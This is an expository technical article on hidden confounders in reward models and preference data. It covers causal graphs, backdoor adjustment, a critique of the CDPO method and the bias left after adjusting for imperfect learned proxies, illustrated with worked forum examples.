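# Adjusting for Hidden Confounders Through Learned Proxies in Reward Models and Preference Data

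## Preference data, hidden context and what it means to adjust

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how much people would like a response, usually text from a language model, and expresses the estimate as a score. Developers fit reward models to preference data, which record which of two responses a person (or a model acting as judge) preferred, or how someone rated a response. Developers then use the scores to train another model or choose among its outputs. Reward models easily learn accidental patterns in preference data. If long answers tend to win, a reward model may learn to favour length, whether or not people liked the answers for their length.

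Some remedies come from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. These methods attribute the accidental pattern to a confounder, a common cause of the response's features and its rating, and try to remove its influence by comparing cases where the confounder is similar. The confounder is often unrecorded, so some methods train a model to learn a proxy from the data, a variable that carries information about the confounder without being equal to it.

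### From judgements to scores

Reward models are mostly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the choice between rankings and ratings as the largest decision in collecting preference data. To rank responses, a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks a preference on a scale, often five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight steps, which rules out ties, but training still reduced each answer to a binary signal. A rating scores a single response, for instance from 1 to 5 or with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of a chat application. Developers can turn ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated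 one.

Forums supply preference data without hired labellers. *WorldPM* (2025), which presents a large preference model, scores each StackExchange reply by its upvotes minus its downvotes, adds one point if the asker accepted it, and makes a preference pair of any two replies with different scores. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 preferences over comments from 18 Reddit communities, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). It counts one comment as preferred to another only if the preferred comment was posted later and still has the higher score. This rule guards against one distortion, since older comments have had longer to collect votes.

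To fit a reward model, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and ties the chance of winning to the gap between scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model that produces r is typically a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns its final hidden state (its internal representation of the text) into a single number. Training adjusts the model to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the recorded pairs.

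*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model. It replaces r in the same loss with β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where β is a constant, π is the language model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference model. The ratio is how much more probable π makes a response than π₀ does. Developers can then train the language model directly on the pairs, so whatever distorts the pairs distorts the language model too.

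### What the records leave out

The Bradley-Terry fit gives each response one score, although the judgement usually depended on more than the text. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for any information that affects the judgement but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the labeller's identity, the instructions the labeller followed, or the day of the week. Developers sometimes create it on purpose. *KARMA* (2026) builds a reward model from about 80,000 Reddit posts and 400,000 comments, and withholds the site's metadata from one of the model's two versions, on the hypothesis that such signals encourage shortcuts. Any metadata that had affected the votes then became hidden context for that version.

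A reward model has to average over hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, its fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. These users mildly prefer content about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while poorer users depend on the grant. If 80% of users are well off, information about the grant loses 80% of comparisons and gets the lower score, because Borda count doesn't account for how much each comparison matters to the user.

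Income in this example affects people's verdicts but not which texts they judge. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe a further difficulty that arises when the hidden context affects both. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, so they receive answers full of jargon, and they also tend to like such answers. Jargon therefore looks popular in the pooled data. Some of that popularity is due to the readers being experts, but a reward model without the reader's expertise as an input will attribute it to the jargon.

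### A forum with a hidden confounder

Reply length is a realistic example of this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that RLHF amplifies a slight skew towards length. It also reports that balancing the data by length lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Part of the association between length and preference is therefore genuine, and developers need to know how much.

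Imagine a forum on which half the askers want depth (U = 1) and half want a quick answer (U = 0). The people who write replies can see which kind of asker they have, but the dataset does not record it. Let A = 1 stand for a long reply and Y = 1 for a good rating. Writers respond to what they see:

P(A=1 | U=1) = 0.8 and P(A=1 | U=0) = 0.2

Ratings depend on length a little and on the asker a good deal, since askers who want depth are also generous raters:

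P(Y=1 | A, U) = 0.3 + 0.1·A + 0.4·U

The dataset contains one rated reply per question. If it contained two, they would share the same U, and an influence that adds equally to both scores would cancel out of a Bradley-Terry comparison. Such an influence does not cancel when ratings from different askers are pooled. The expected counts in 1,000 replies are as follows.

| Asker wants | Reply | Number of replies | Good ratings | Share good |
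|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Long | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| Depth | Short | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Quick answer | Long | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Quick answer | Short | 400 | 120 | 0.30 |

An analyst without the first column finds 360 good ratings among 500 long replies and 190 among 500 short ones. The raw difference is 0.72 − 0.38 = 0.34, but within each kind of asker, length raises the share of good ratings by only 0.10. The remaining 0.24 arises because long replies went mostly to people who rate generously. If a developer relied on the raw difference and trained a model to give everyone long replies, switching from all short replies to all long ones would raise the share of good ratings by 0.10, less than a third of the expected gain.

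### Causal graphs and the do-notation

Causal graphs make this reasoning precise. In Pearl's (2009) *Causal inference in statistics*, each variable is a node, and an arrow marks a possible direct influence of one variable on another. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct influence, while a drawn arrow allows an influence of any strength, including zero. The forum's graph has three arrows: U → A, U → Y and A → Y.

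The notation do(A=1) stands for an intervention that makes every reply long, whatever the asker wanted. In the graph it deletes all arrows into A and leaves the rest of the system as it was. P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is then the share of good ratings in a forum where everybody has to write long replies, whereas P(Y=1 | A=1) is the share among replies that happened to be long. The causal effect of length is

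P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0))

In the forum, the two kinds of probability differ because of the path A ← U → Y. Pearl calls a path from treatment to outcome a backdoor path if it begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Such paths carry association but no effect of A.

A mediator lies on a path that carries the effect. Perhaps long replies earn better ratings because they have room for a worked example, so that A → worked example → Y. Like a confounder, the worked example correlates with both length and rating, so an analyst cannot tell the two roles apart from correlations alone. But the analyst needs to adjust for a confounder and not for a mediator. Comparing long and short replies only among those with a worked example would remove part of the effect being estimated.

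### The backdoor formula

Adjusting for a set of variables S gives the right answer if S satisfies Pearl's backdoor criterion. No member of S may be a descendant of the treatment, meaning something the treatment affects directly or through other variables, and S must block every backdoor path. Holding fixed a common cause on a path, or a link in a chain, blocks that path. A collider, which is a common effect of two variables on the path, already blocks it, and holding the collider fixed removes that block. Pearl illustrates this with two coin tosses, which are independent until a witness reports that at least one came up tails. Heads on the first coin then implies tails on the second. Adjusting for more variables can therefore create bias as well as remove it.

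In the forum, U alone satisfies the criterion, and the backdoor formula reads

P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) = Σᵤ P(Y=1 | A=a, U=u) · P(U=u)

For long replies this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60, and for short replies 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The difference, 0.10, is the true effect. The raw comparison averages the same four rates with different weights. Among long replies, 80% of askers want depth, so the raw figure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72. Among short replies, only 20% do, so it is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Adjustment replaces these two mixtures of askers with the mixture in the whole forum.

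The formula needs all four rates, so it requires overlap, meaning that both long and short replies occur at every level of U. If writers always gave depth-seekers a long reply, there would be no data on short replies to them, and P(Y=1 | A=0, U=1) would have no value. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created this lack of overlap with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where one group of prompts is judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They gave each reward model the labeller's objective as an input, so the confounder was observed. When the objective fully determined the type of prompt in training, all three model designs did well on familiar combinations but scored just under 55% on those missing from training, where guessing would give about 50%. Every design became more accurate on these combinations as they mixed the prompts across the objectives.

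### Identification and estimation

An effect is identified if the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. In Pearl's definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of observed data must also have the same effect. Estimation comes afterwards and concerns how closely a finite sample can approximate the effect.

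Without U, the forum fails the test, because its records contain only A and Y, and forums where length has a different effect could have produced the same records. Suppose U has no influence on ratings and P(Y=1 | A) = 0.38 + 0.34·A. The shares of good ratings are still 0.72 and 0.38, but the effect of length is now 0.34. A third forum could have the original writers and P(Y=1 | A, U) = 0.25 − 0.05·A + 0.65·U. This gives the same shares, although a long reply lowers the probability of a good rating by 0.05. No calculation on A and Y can distinguish the three forums.

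More data does not remove the bias. With 1,000 replies, a 95% confidence interval for the raw difference runs from about 0.28 to 0.40. With 100,000, it narrows to between 0.33 and 0.35, but the raw difference is still the wrong quantity to estimate. A better estimator does not remove the bias either. Pearl makes this point about propensity scores, the estimated probabilities of treatment that are often used to weight or match cases. They are an efficient way to compute the backdoor formula, but they cannot be expected to reduce bias when the variables in the formula fail the backdoor criterion.

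Weak overlap, by contrast, is an estimation problem. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the responses used to train reward models, then tested the models on responses where the correlation was negative. Test accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. Responses that did well on one quality and poorly on the other were rare at 0.9 but still present, so unlimited data would in principle have recovered the lost accuracy.

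The forum's analyst cannot adjust for U directly, because it is missing from every record. Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, restate the general result that a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome usually leaves the effect unidentified, and they build on earlier work in which two suitable proxies restore identification. Some debiasing methods instead adjust for a substitute learned from the data. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), for example, infers groups by soft clustering, which gives each case a degree of membership in every group, and adjusts for these groups as though they were the unobserved circumstance. The backdoor formula gives a number whatever variable is used in place of U, so it matters how far that number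 can be from 0.10 when the variable is only a learned substitute.

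## Deciding which effect is wanted and whether the hidden context confounds it

The forum's analyst wanted the effect of one feature, length, whereas a developer training a reward model usually wants a score for the whole response. Whether hidden context biases an estimate depends on which of these is being estimated and on how the responses were produced. Both need to be settled before choosing a proxy, because sometimes there is nothing to adjust for.

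### Three possible targets

Let x be a prompt, y a response, u a context, and L = 1 a favourable verdict, such as a good rating on the forum. For paired data, y stands for both responses and L = 1 means the first one was preferred.

An attribute effect is the change in P(L=1) when an intervention alters one feature of a response and leaves the rest alone. The in-context reward concerns a whole response. It is the probability of a favourable verdict given the mixture of contexts in which that prompt arises:

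Σᵤ P(L=1 | x, y, u) · P(u | x)

The all-context reward takes the same verdicts but weights each context by how common it is overall, whatever the prompt:

Σᵤ P(L=1 | x, y, u) · P(u)

In the forum example, a long reply beats a short one by 0.10 under either set of weights, because length helps equally with both kinds of asker. Suppose instead that askers who want depth rate 80% of long replies and 50% of short ones as good, while askers who want a quick answer do so for 30% of long replies and 70% of short ones. The all-context reward is then 0.55 for a long reply and 0.60 for a short one, whatever the question. If the wording of a question makes it 90% likely that the asker wants depth, the in-context reward is 0.75 for a long reply and 0.52 for a short one. A model trained on the all-context reward would still give this asker a short reply.

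The effect of an attribute such as length is hard to isolate because a longer text usually contains more detail as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues, in *RATE*, use a language model to rewrite responses so that one attribute changes, and measure the change in a reward model's score. They call the rewrites imperfect counterfactuals. Their method estimates an attribute's effect on the reward model's score, which can differ from its effect on people. If a reward model had learned the forum's raw difference, it would add about 0.34 for length, and perfect rewrites would correctly find 0.34, although the effect on askers is 0.10.

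### When fixing the prompt is enough

We can use Pearl's causal graphs to check whether hidden context can bias a reward. If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, it d-separates them, and the graph implies that the two are independent given that set.

Suppose a language model samples a response from the recorded prompt and uses nothing else. The context influences the prompt, because people with different needs ask different things, and it influences the verdict. Two backdoor paths lead from the response to the verdict:

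response ← prompt ← context → verdict

response ← prompt → verdict

Fixing the prompt blocks both paths. For a given prompt, the response depends only on the sampler's random draws, which are independent of the context, so P(L=1 | do(y), x) = P(L=1 | x, y), which is the in-context reward. With enough data, a reward model that takes the full prompt as input will estimate this reward correctly, even though nobody recorded u.

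The HH-RLHF dataset comes close to this arrangement. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), each record has a prompt and two model-generated responses. Crowdworkers did the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks separately, and for harmlessness they tried to write prompts that would provoke harmful output. The task therefore affected the prompts and the verdicts, but it affected the responses only through the prompts. However, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating the models weekly with fresh feedback. If the labellers or the balance of tasks changed over the same weeks, the date would be a common cause of responses and verdicts, and fixing the prompt alone would not remove this confounding.

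The result covers only hidden context. Long samples may still be more detailed than short samples from the same prompt, so other features of the text can confound the effect of length. Unlike hidden context, those features are in the recorded text, so an analyst can look for them.

### What reopens the path

Human authors often know things that aren't in the prompt. The forum's writers could see what kind of person was asking, which adds an arrow from context to response. The path response ← context → verdict does not pass through the prompt, so it stays open even when the prompt is held fixed. A chat assistant that reads a stored profile of the user creates the same path if the dataset keeps only the user's message. Adding the profile to the record would close the path.

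A coarse summary of the prompt also leaves the path partly open. If the model was given a long conversation and the analyst holds fixed only its topic or its last few hundred words, the rest of the conversation still links the context to the response. This can happen even with a complete dataset, because most prompts occur only once. A reward model therefore has to learn from similar prompts together, and its internal representation determines which prompts count as similar. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts who receive jargon and like it, the confounding returns if the reward model treats experts' and laypeople's questions as similar.

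Selective feedback can create the problem even when a model has sampled every response from the prompt alone. Suppose a model tosses a coin to choose between a long and a short reply for each of 2,000 askers. Half want depth and half want a quick answer, and there are 500 cases of each combination of asker and length. If 80% of askers leave a rating when the length suits them and 20% do when it does not, the dataset contains 400 long and 100 short replies to askers who want depth, and 100 long and 400 short replies to askers who want a quick answer. These are the counts in the forum's table, so with the original rating probabilities the raw difference is again 0.34. Leaving a rating is a collider between length and context, and an analyst who looks only at rated replies conditions on it.

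Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, address this kind of data. They train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes, and start from the observation that users tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. Their method estimates a propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response, and uses it to reweight the training examples. A separate term in the loss corrects for errors in the feedback itself. They report gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks, WildGuardMix and HarmBench. (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the name CausalRM to a different method, which tries to separate reward-relevant factors from spurious ones inside the model.)

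Reweighting works if the propensity accounts for whatever drives the selection. In the coin-toss example, an analyst who knew the context could weight each rating by 1/0.8 or 1/0.2 and recover the four equal groups. An analyst who estimates the propensity from the reply alone finds that half of all long replies and half of all short ones received a rating, so every weight is the same and the estimate stays at 0.34. If satisfied users are also twice as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, adjusting for the context is not enough. In a group where 40% of users like the reply, 57% of those who respond will like it.

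Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, set out the assumptions more fully for a related method, ImplicitRM. They model a copy as occurring when the user both likes the response and acts on it, neither of which is recorded separately. A user who didn't copy a response may have liked it but had no use for a copy. The method estimates the probability of each combination of liking and acting, and treats the two events as independent given the text. They prove that the training objective is unbiased if these probabilities are correct.

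Propensities are hard to estimate because a copy rate constrains only the product of the share of users who liked a response and the share of those who acted on it. If 30% of users copy a response, perhaps 60% liked it and half of those acted, or perhaps 30% liked it and all of them acted. The model needs additional structure to distinguish these cases. It is also doubtful that liking and acting are independent given the text if people act on what they feel strongly about, as Wang, Pan and colleagues suppose, since readers of the same text differ in how much they like it. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM by hiding labels in datasets of explicit ratings according to propensities they had assigned. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, it explained 79% of the variance in the true labels, against 55% for a model that treated every missing copy as dislike. Real users might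 select their feedback in ways that the assigned propensities don't capture.

### Contexts that cancel and contexts that change the verdict

A context that only makes a person score both responses in a pair more generously cancels out. If r(x, y, u) = s(x, y) + c(x, u), the difference between the scores of two responses for one person in one context is s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂). The cancellation fails when a developer builds the pair from ratings by two people with different values of c. It can also fail for forum votes, because two comments on the same post may attract different voters.

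A context that changes what people value adds a term m(y, u) that depends on both the response y and the context u. When two responses are compared, the difference m(y₁, u) − m(y₂, u) remains in the comparison. Statisticians call such a context an effect modifier. If the responses are independent of the context given the prompt, the context is not a confounder, but a reward model with one score per response still has to combine conflicting judgments from different contexts.

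The Borda-count theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues describes how a reward model combines preferences from different hidden contexts. The theorem assumes that pairs are chosen uniformly at random, so the hidden context doesn't influence which responses people compare, but it still affects the scores. In their synthetic test, the alternatives are numbers a between 0 and 1. The utility of a is a when a is below 0.8, and otherwise either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss. The alternative 0.9 therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, which is higher than the utility of 0.7. But 0.9 beats a random alternative only half the time, while 0.7 does so 80% of the time, so the learned score ranks 0.7 higher. When they trained a model on such comparisons, its scores followed the Borda count closely.

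They also proved that the learned ranking matches expected utility when the deviations due to context are independent and follow the same distribution for every alternative, except for some unusual distributions. That condition fails when a context matters much more for some responses than for others, as with the Pell Grant. Any algorithm that uses only which alternative won will get the ranking by expected utility wrong for some utilities and contexts, even with unlimited data.

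Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of combining contexts in a real dataset, HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on its helpfulness judgements, one on its harmlessness judgements and one on both, then gave each model pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into harmful output. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. A developer may think 25.1% is too high, but the right figure depends on how much weight each objective deserves for such prompts, and removing confounding would not settle that.

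### CDPO and a confounder on record

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats the same two objectives as a confounder. Its method, CDPO, adds a backdoor adjustment to DPO. CDPO is useful to study before any learned proxy because its adjustment variable, U, is recorded metadata. U is the task mode (helpfulness or harmlessness) in HH-RLHF and the subreddit where the post appeared in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

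Their graph for HH-RLHF has arrows from the mode to the prompt and the verdict, from the prompt to the responses, and from the responses to the verdict. For SHP they add an arrow from the subreddit to the responses, since the people who write replies know which community they are writing for. They assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that U includes every confounder of the prompt, the responses and the verdict. They then treat the prompt and both responses together as the treatment, and the backdoor formula gives

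P(L=1 | do(x, y₁, y₂)) = Σᵤ P(L=1 | x, y₁, y₂, u) · P(u)

This is the all-context reward for a pair. They concede that the adjustment may be incomplete if the records lack an important confounder. They suggest that later work could use language models to infer or cluster such factors.

During training, CDPO draws K contexts from P(u) for each recorded pair and inserts each one into the prompt as text. It computes the DPO loss under each context and averages the K losses. Le and colleagues used both modes as the contexts for HH-RLHF, and four sampled subreddits for SHP.

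The published algorithm has a serious gap at this step. The backdoor formula requires the verdicts people gave in each context, but the algorithm ignores which context a verdict came from. It reuses a verdict from a harmlessness task under the helpfulness tag, as though a helpfulness labeller had made the same choice. The tags are random and carry no information about the verdicts, so a flexible model that minimises this loss will learn the same preference under every tag, which is the pooled P(L=1 | x, y₁, y₂) that ordinary DPO learns.

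If an analyst attaches the tags "depth" and "quick" to the forum's 1,000 ratings at random, about 72% of long replies and 38% of short ones will have good ratings under either tag, so averaging over the tags gives 0.34 again. To get 0.10, the analyst has to estimate the four rates using each asker's real type and then average them.

The averaged loss is an upper bound on the loss for the adjusted preference. Le and colleagues note that the two losses are equal when the preference is the same in every context. In that case there is no confounding to remove.

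When U has few values, CDPO sets P(u) by giving each value equal weight. Equal weights suit HH-RLHF, which Siththaranjan and colleagues describe as half helpfulness and half harmlessness comparisons. They would be a poor description of SHP. Its Hugging Face page lists 57,096 training comparisons from the engineering subreddit (16.4% of the total) and 2,706 from the social science one (0.8%), while equal weights would give each of the 18 subreddits 5.6%. A developer might have good reasons to weight every community equally, but the result would no longer be an average over the population in the data.

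The reported results mostly favour CDPO. Le and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on each dataset and compared CDPO with DPO and with β-DPO, a variant that adjusts the constant β for each batch and filters the data. CDPO had the highest accuracy at predicting held-out preferences in all six cases. On SHP, CDPO scored 0.637 to 0.645 and DPO scored 0.586 to 0.606. On HH-RLHF, CDPO scored 0.582 to 0.629 and DPO scored 0.574 to 0.602. These accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs. The standard error would then be about 0.03, as large as many of the gains.

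As a second measure, a judge model compared each fine-tuned model's output with the response people had preferred in the dataset. CDPO had the highest win rate in five of the six cases. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, on HH-RLHF, where CDPO scored 0.575, plain DPO 0.582 and β-DPO 0.599. When Le and colleagues repeated some comparisons with other judges, CDPO came first for Qwen2.5-3B but scored slightly below β-DPO for the smallest model (0.580 versus 0.582).

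The judge was instructed to compare responses only on helpfulness, even for prompts from the harmlessness task. In one published example, a user who wants to run phishing scams asks whether password-cracking software is easy to use. CDPO's response is that the software is easy to use and available on the internet, and the judge prefers this to the dataset's response. This win rate therefore measures preference only in the helpfulness context, although the adjustment is supposed to average over two contexts.

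### Weighting by P(u) or by P(u | x)

Even if the algorithm were repaired to use each verdict's real context, it would still be unclear whether HH-RLHF needs the adjustment. In Le and colleagues' graph for that dataset, no arrow runs from the mode to the responses, so conditioning on the prompt d-separates the two. Ordinary DPO always compares responses to the same prompt, so in principle it already recovers the in-context preference. Replacing P(u | x) with P(u) therefore changes the target without removing any bias from the comparison. The confounding in that graph concerns the effect of the prompt, which a developer choosing between two responses to the same prompt does not need.

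The new target can be strange. Le and colleagues give "Explain how to hack a phone" as a typical prompt from the harmlessness task. In a hypothetical case, 98% of such prompts come from that task, harmlessness labellers prefer a refusal 90% of the time, and helpfulness labellers would prefer one 20% of the time. The in-context preference for refusing is then about 0.89. With equal weights it falls to 0.55, because half the weight goes to helpfulness labellers, who almost never judge such prompts.

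It is also difficult to estimate. Of 1,000 such prompts, only 20 would have helpfulness verdicts, and none would if the wording completely revealed the mode. Overlap would then fail, and the model would have to guess the missing verdicts from other prompts. Le and colleagues also cut prompts to at most 256 tokens (roughly 200 English words), which can obscure the mode in long conversations. Because this hides text that the response generator saw, it can introduce confounding that the full prompt would have blocked, even though it might appear to improve overlap.

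There is still a reasonable case for using P(u), because the P(u | x) in a dataset reflects how the data were collected. Workers asked about hacking phones because Anthropic had told them to provoke the model, whereas an ordinary user with the same question may be locked out of their own phone. If the link between prompts and contexts will not hold in deployment, a model that relies on it will serve some users badly. Le and colleagues give this sort of shift between groups as a reason for adjusting. P(u) gives the right weights if prompts in deployment carry no information about the context. If they carry some, the developer would do better to estimate P(u | x) for the deployed system.

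The case for some adjustment is stronger in SHP, because the community influences the replies directly and even the in-context reward may need adjustment. One alternative is to randomise. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) presents two methods for texts that each have a numerical outcome, such as a reader's rating. Le and colleagues left both out of their comparison because one requires randomised data and the other a separate model of the outcomes. Reddit did not assign replies to communities at random, but it did record which subreddit each post belongs to. Since each post has only one, P(u | x) puts all its weight on that subreddit, and a developer who wants the in-context reward can train ordinary DPO with the real subreddit in the prompt.

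## What adjusting for one imperfect proxy leaves behind

Suppose a developer clusters a model's hidden states for the forum's questions into two groups and uses the group label W in place of U, the unrecorded type of asker. Suppose also that W matches the asker's real type 80% of the time, and that its errors are what epidemiologists call nondifferential, meaning they don't depend on the reply's length or its rating. This assumption about the errors is optimistic for a learned cluster, and it can fail if the clustering uses the reply or the ratings.

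### The leftover bias

The clusters divide the 1,000 replies as follows.

| Cluster | Reply | Number of replies | Good ratings | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (W = 1) | Long | 340 | 264 | 0.776 |
| Depth (W = 1) | Short | 160 | 80 | 0.500 |
| Quick answer (W = 0) | Long | 160 | 96 | 0.600 |
| Quick answer (W = 0) | Short | 340 | 110 | 0.324 |

Long replies do better by 0.276 in both clusters, so adjusting for W with the backdoor formula also gives 0.276. The raw difference was 0.34 and the true effect is 0.10, so the adjustment removes 0.064 of the 0.24 bias and leaves about 74% of it.

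The bias remains because each cluster still contains both kinds of asker, and the writers still treat them differently. In the depth cluster, 320 of the 340 long replies (94%) went to askers who wanted depth, but only 80 of the 160 short ones (50%) did. Once length and U are fixed, W has no further bearing on the rating, so the average rating in any cell of the table is

E[Y | A=a, W=w] = 0.3 + 0.1·a + 0.4·P(U=1 | A=a, W=w)

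Subtracting the value for short replies from the value for long ones gives 0.10 plus the leftover bias in that cluster:

0.4 × [P(U=1 | A=1, W=w) − P(U=1 | A=0, W=w)]

The bias left within each cluster is the effect of U on the rating times the difference in the share of depth-seekers between long and short replies. In the depth cluster it is 0.4 × (0.941 − 0.500) = 0.176, and it is the same in the other cluster. The total bias is the average over the clusters, weighted by size, so it is also 0.176.

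*On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012) uses the causal graph to explain the problem. W is a noisy measurement of U and does not lie on the path A ← U → Y, so holding W fixed leaves that path open. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) makes the same point about a classifier's predictions of an unrecorded confounder, and adds that measuring the classifier's accuracy requires some true values of U.

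The bias shrinks slowly as the clusters improve.

| Askers in the right cluster | Estimated effect | Share of the bias left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.340 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.314 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.276 | 74% |
| 90% | 0.212 | 47% |
| 95% | 0.164 | 27% |
| 99% | 0.115 | 6% |

Even with a proxy that is 95% accurate, the adjusted estimate in this example overstates the effect by nearly two thirds. Errors bias the estimate most where one kind of asker is rare. Only 100 short replies went to depth-seekers, while 400 went to people who wanted a quick answer. If the proxy misclassifies 5% of each group, the short replies it labels as going to depth-seekers include 95 that did and 20 that went to people who wanted a quick answer.

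### When adjustment is sure to reduce the bias

In the forum, even a poor cluster moves the estimate towards the truth. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011) write in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder* that epidemiologists had relied on this since 1980, when Greenland argued that adjusting for a misclassified binary confounder gives a result between the unadjusted and the true effect. Nobody had proved it until Ogburn and VanderWeele did so for a binary treatment, on the condition that the confounder moves the outcome in the same direction with and without the treatment. They also proved that, under this condition, the bias falls as the proxy becomes more accurate, as long as the proxy is right at least half the time for each value of the confounder.

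The condition concerns U, which the analyst cannot see, but *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2020) proves that it holds for U whenever it holds for a two-valued W. In the first table, the share of good ratings is higher in the depth cluster than in the quick-answer cluster, both for long replies (0.776 versus 0.600) and for short ones (0.500 versus 0.324). An analyst who accepts that U has two values and that the errors are nondifferential can therefore conclude that the effect of length is at most 0.276, though the data do not show how much smaller it is.

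Peña also sampled 10,000 random versions of the causal graph. The adjusted estimate fell between the raw and true effects in 94% of them, although only about half met the condition. The adjusted estimate was usually closer to the raw effect than to the true one.

Adjusting for an imperfect proxy may bring an estimate closer to the true effect without changing the decision. In the earlier variant, where depth-seekers prefer long replies and the other askers prefer short ones, the true effect of length is −0.05, the raw difference is +0.04, and adjusting for the 80% cluster gives +0.016. The adjusted estimate is still positive, so a developer relying on it would still choose long replies.

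Similar guarantees hold for confounders with more than two values, provided the values are ordered. Peña, Balgi and colleagues (2021), in *On the bias of adjusting for a non-differentially mismeasured discrete confounder*, describe a 2013 extension by Ogburn and VanderWeele, which requires that larger misclassifications be no more likely than smaller ones. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, also cover continuous confounders, including those grouped into bands or measured with common kinds of random noise. Their theorem requires that the chance of treatment and the expected outcome each move in only one direction as the confounder increases. It might apply when the confounder is an asker's level of expertise, measured roughly.

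Cluster labels usually have no order. Peña and colleagues prove a result for unordered categories, but only under strict conditions. All values of the confounder must be equally common, and each must make one treatment and one proxy label more likely than the others, which must be equally likely. The treatment must also have as many levels as the confounder, so the result does not cover two reply lengths and three kinds of asker. When Peña and colleagues relaxed the other conditions in simulations with three levels, the result failed increasingly often, up to 22% of the time.

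### When it makes the estimate worse

Ogburn and VanderWeele credit Brenner with showing that adjusting for a misclassified confounder with several levels can increase the bias or reverse its direction. This can happen on a forum where equal numbers of experts, students and beginners ask questions and receive long replies 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, respectively. A long reply again adds 0.10 to the chance of a good rating, and that chance is 0.40 higher for experts and beginners than for students.

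Two thirds of long replies go to the generous groups, and so do two thirds of short ones, so the raw difference equals the true effect of 0.10. If the clustering separates experts from everyone else without error, the estimate among experts is also 0.10. In the other group, long replies go mainly to the stricter students and short ones mainly to the generous beginners, so the estimate is −0.03. The average over both groups is 0.012, which hides almost the whole effect. The raw difference was correct because two biases cancelled, and adjusting for the clusters removed only one of them.

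The same thing can happen with a two-valued confounder that raises the outcome in one treatment group and lowers it in the other. In an example by Ogburn and VanderWeele, the true risk ratio (the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group) is 1.246 and the raw ratio is 1.244. Adjusting for a proxy that catches every case of the confounder but has a 25% false-positive rate gives 1.203. Both raw rates were about 23% too high, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. Adjustment brought both rates closer to the truth, but by different amounts, so the remaining errors no longer cancelled. Better measurement does not always help either, since a proxy that caught only 68% of cases would have completely removed the bias in this example's odds ratio.

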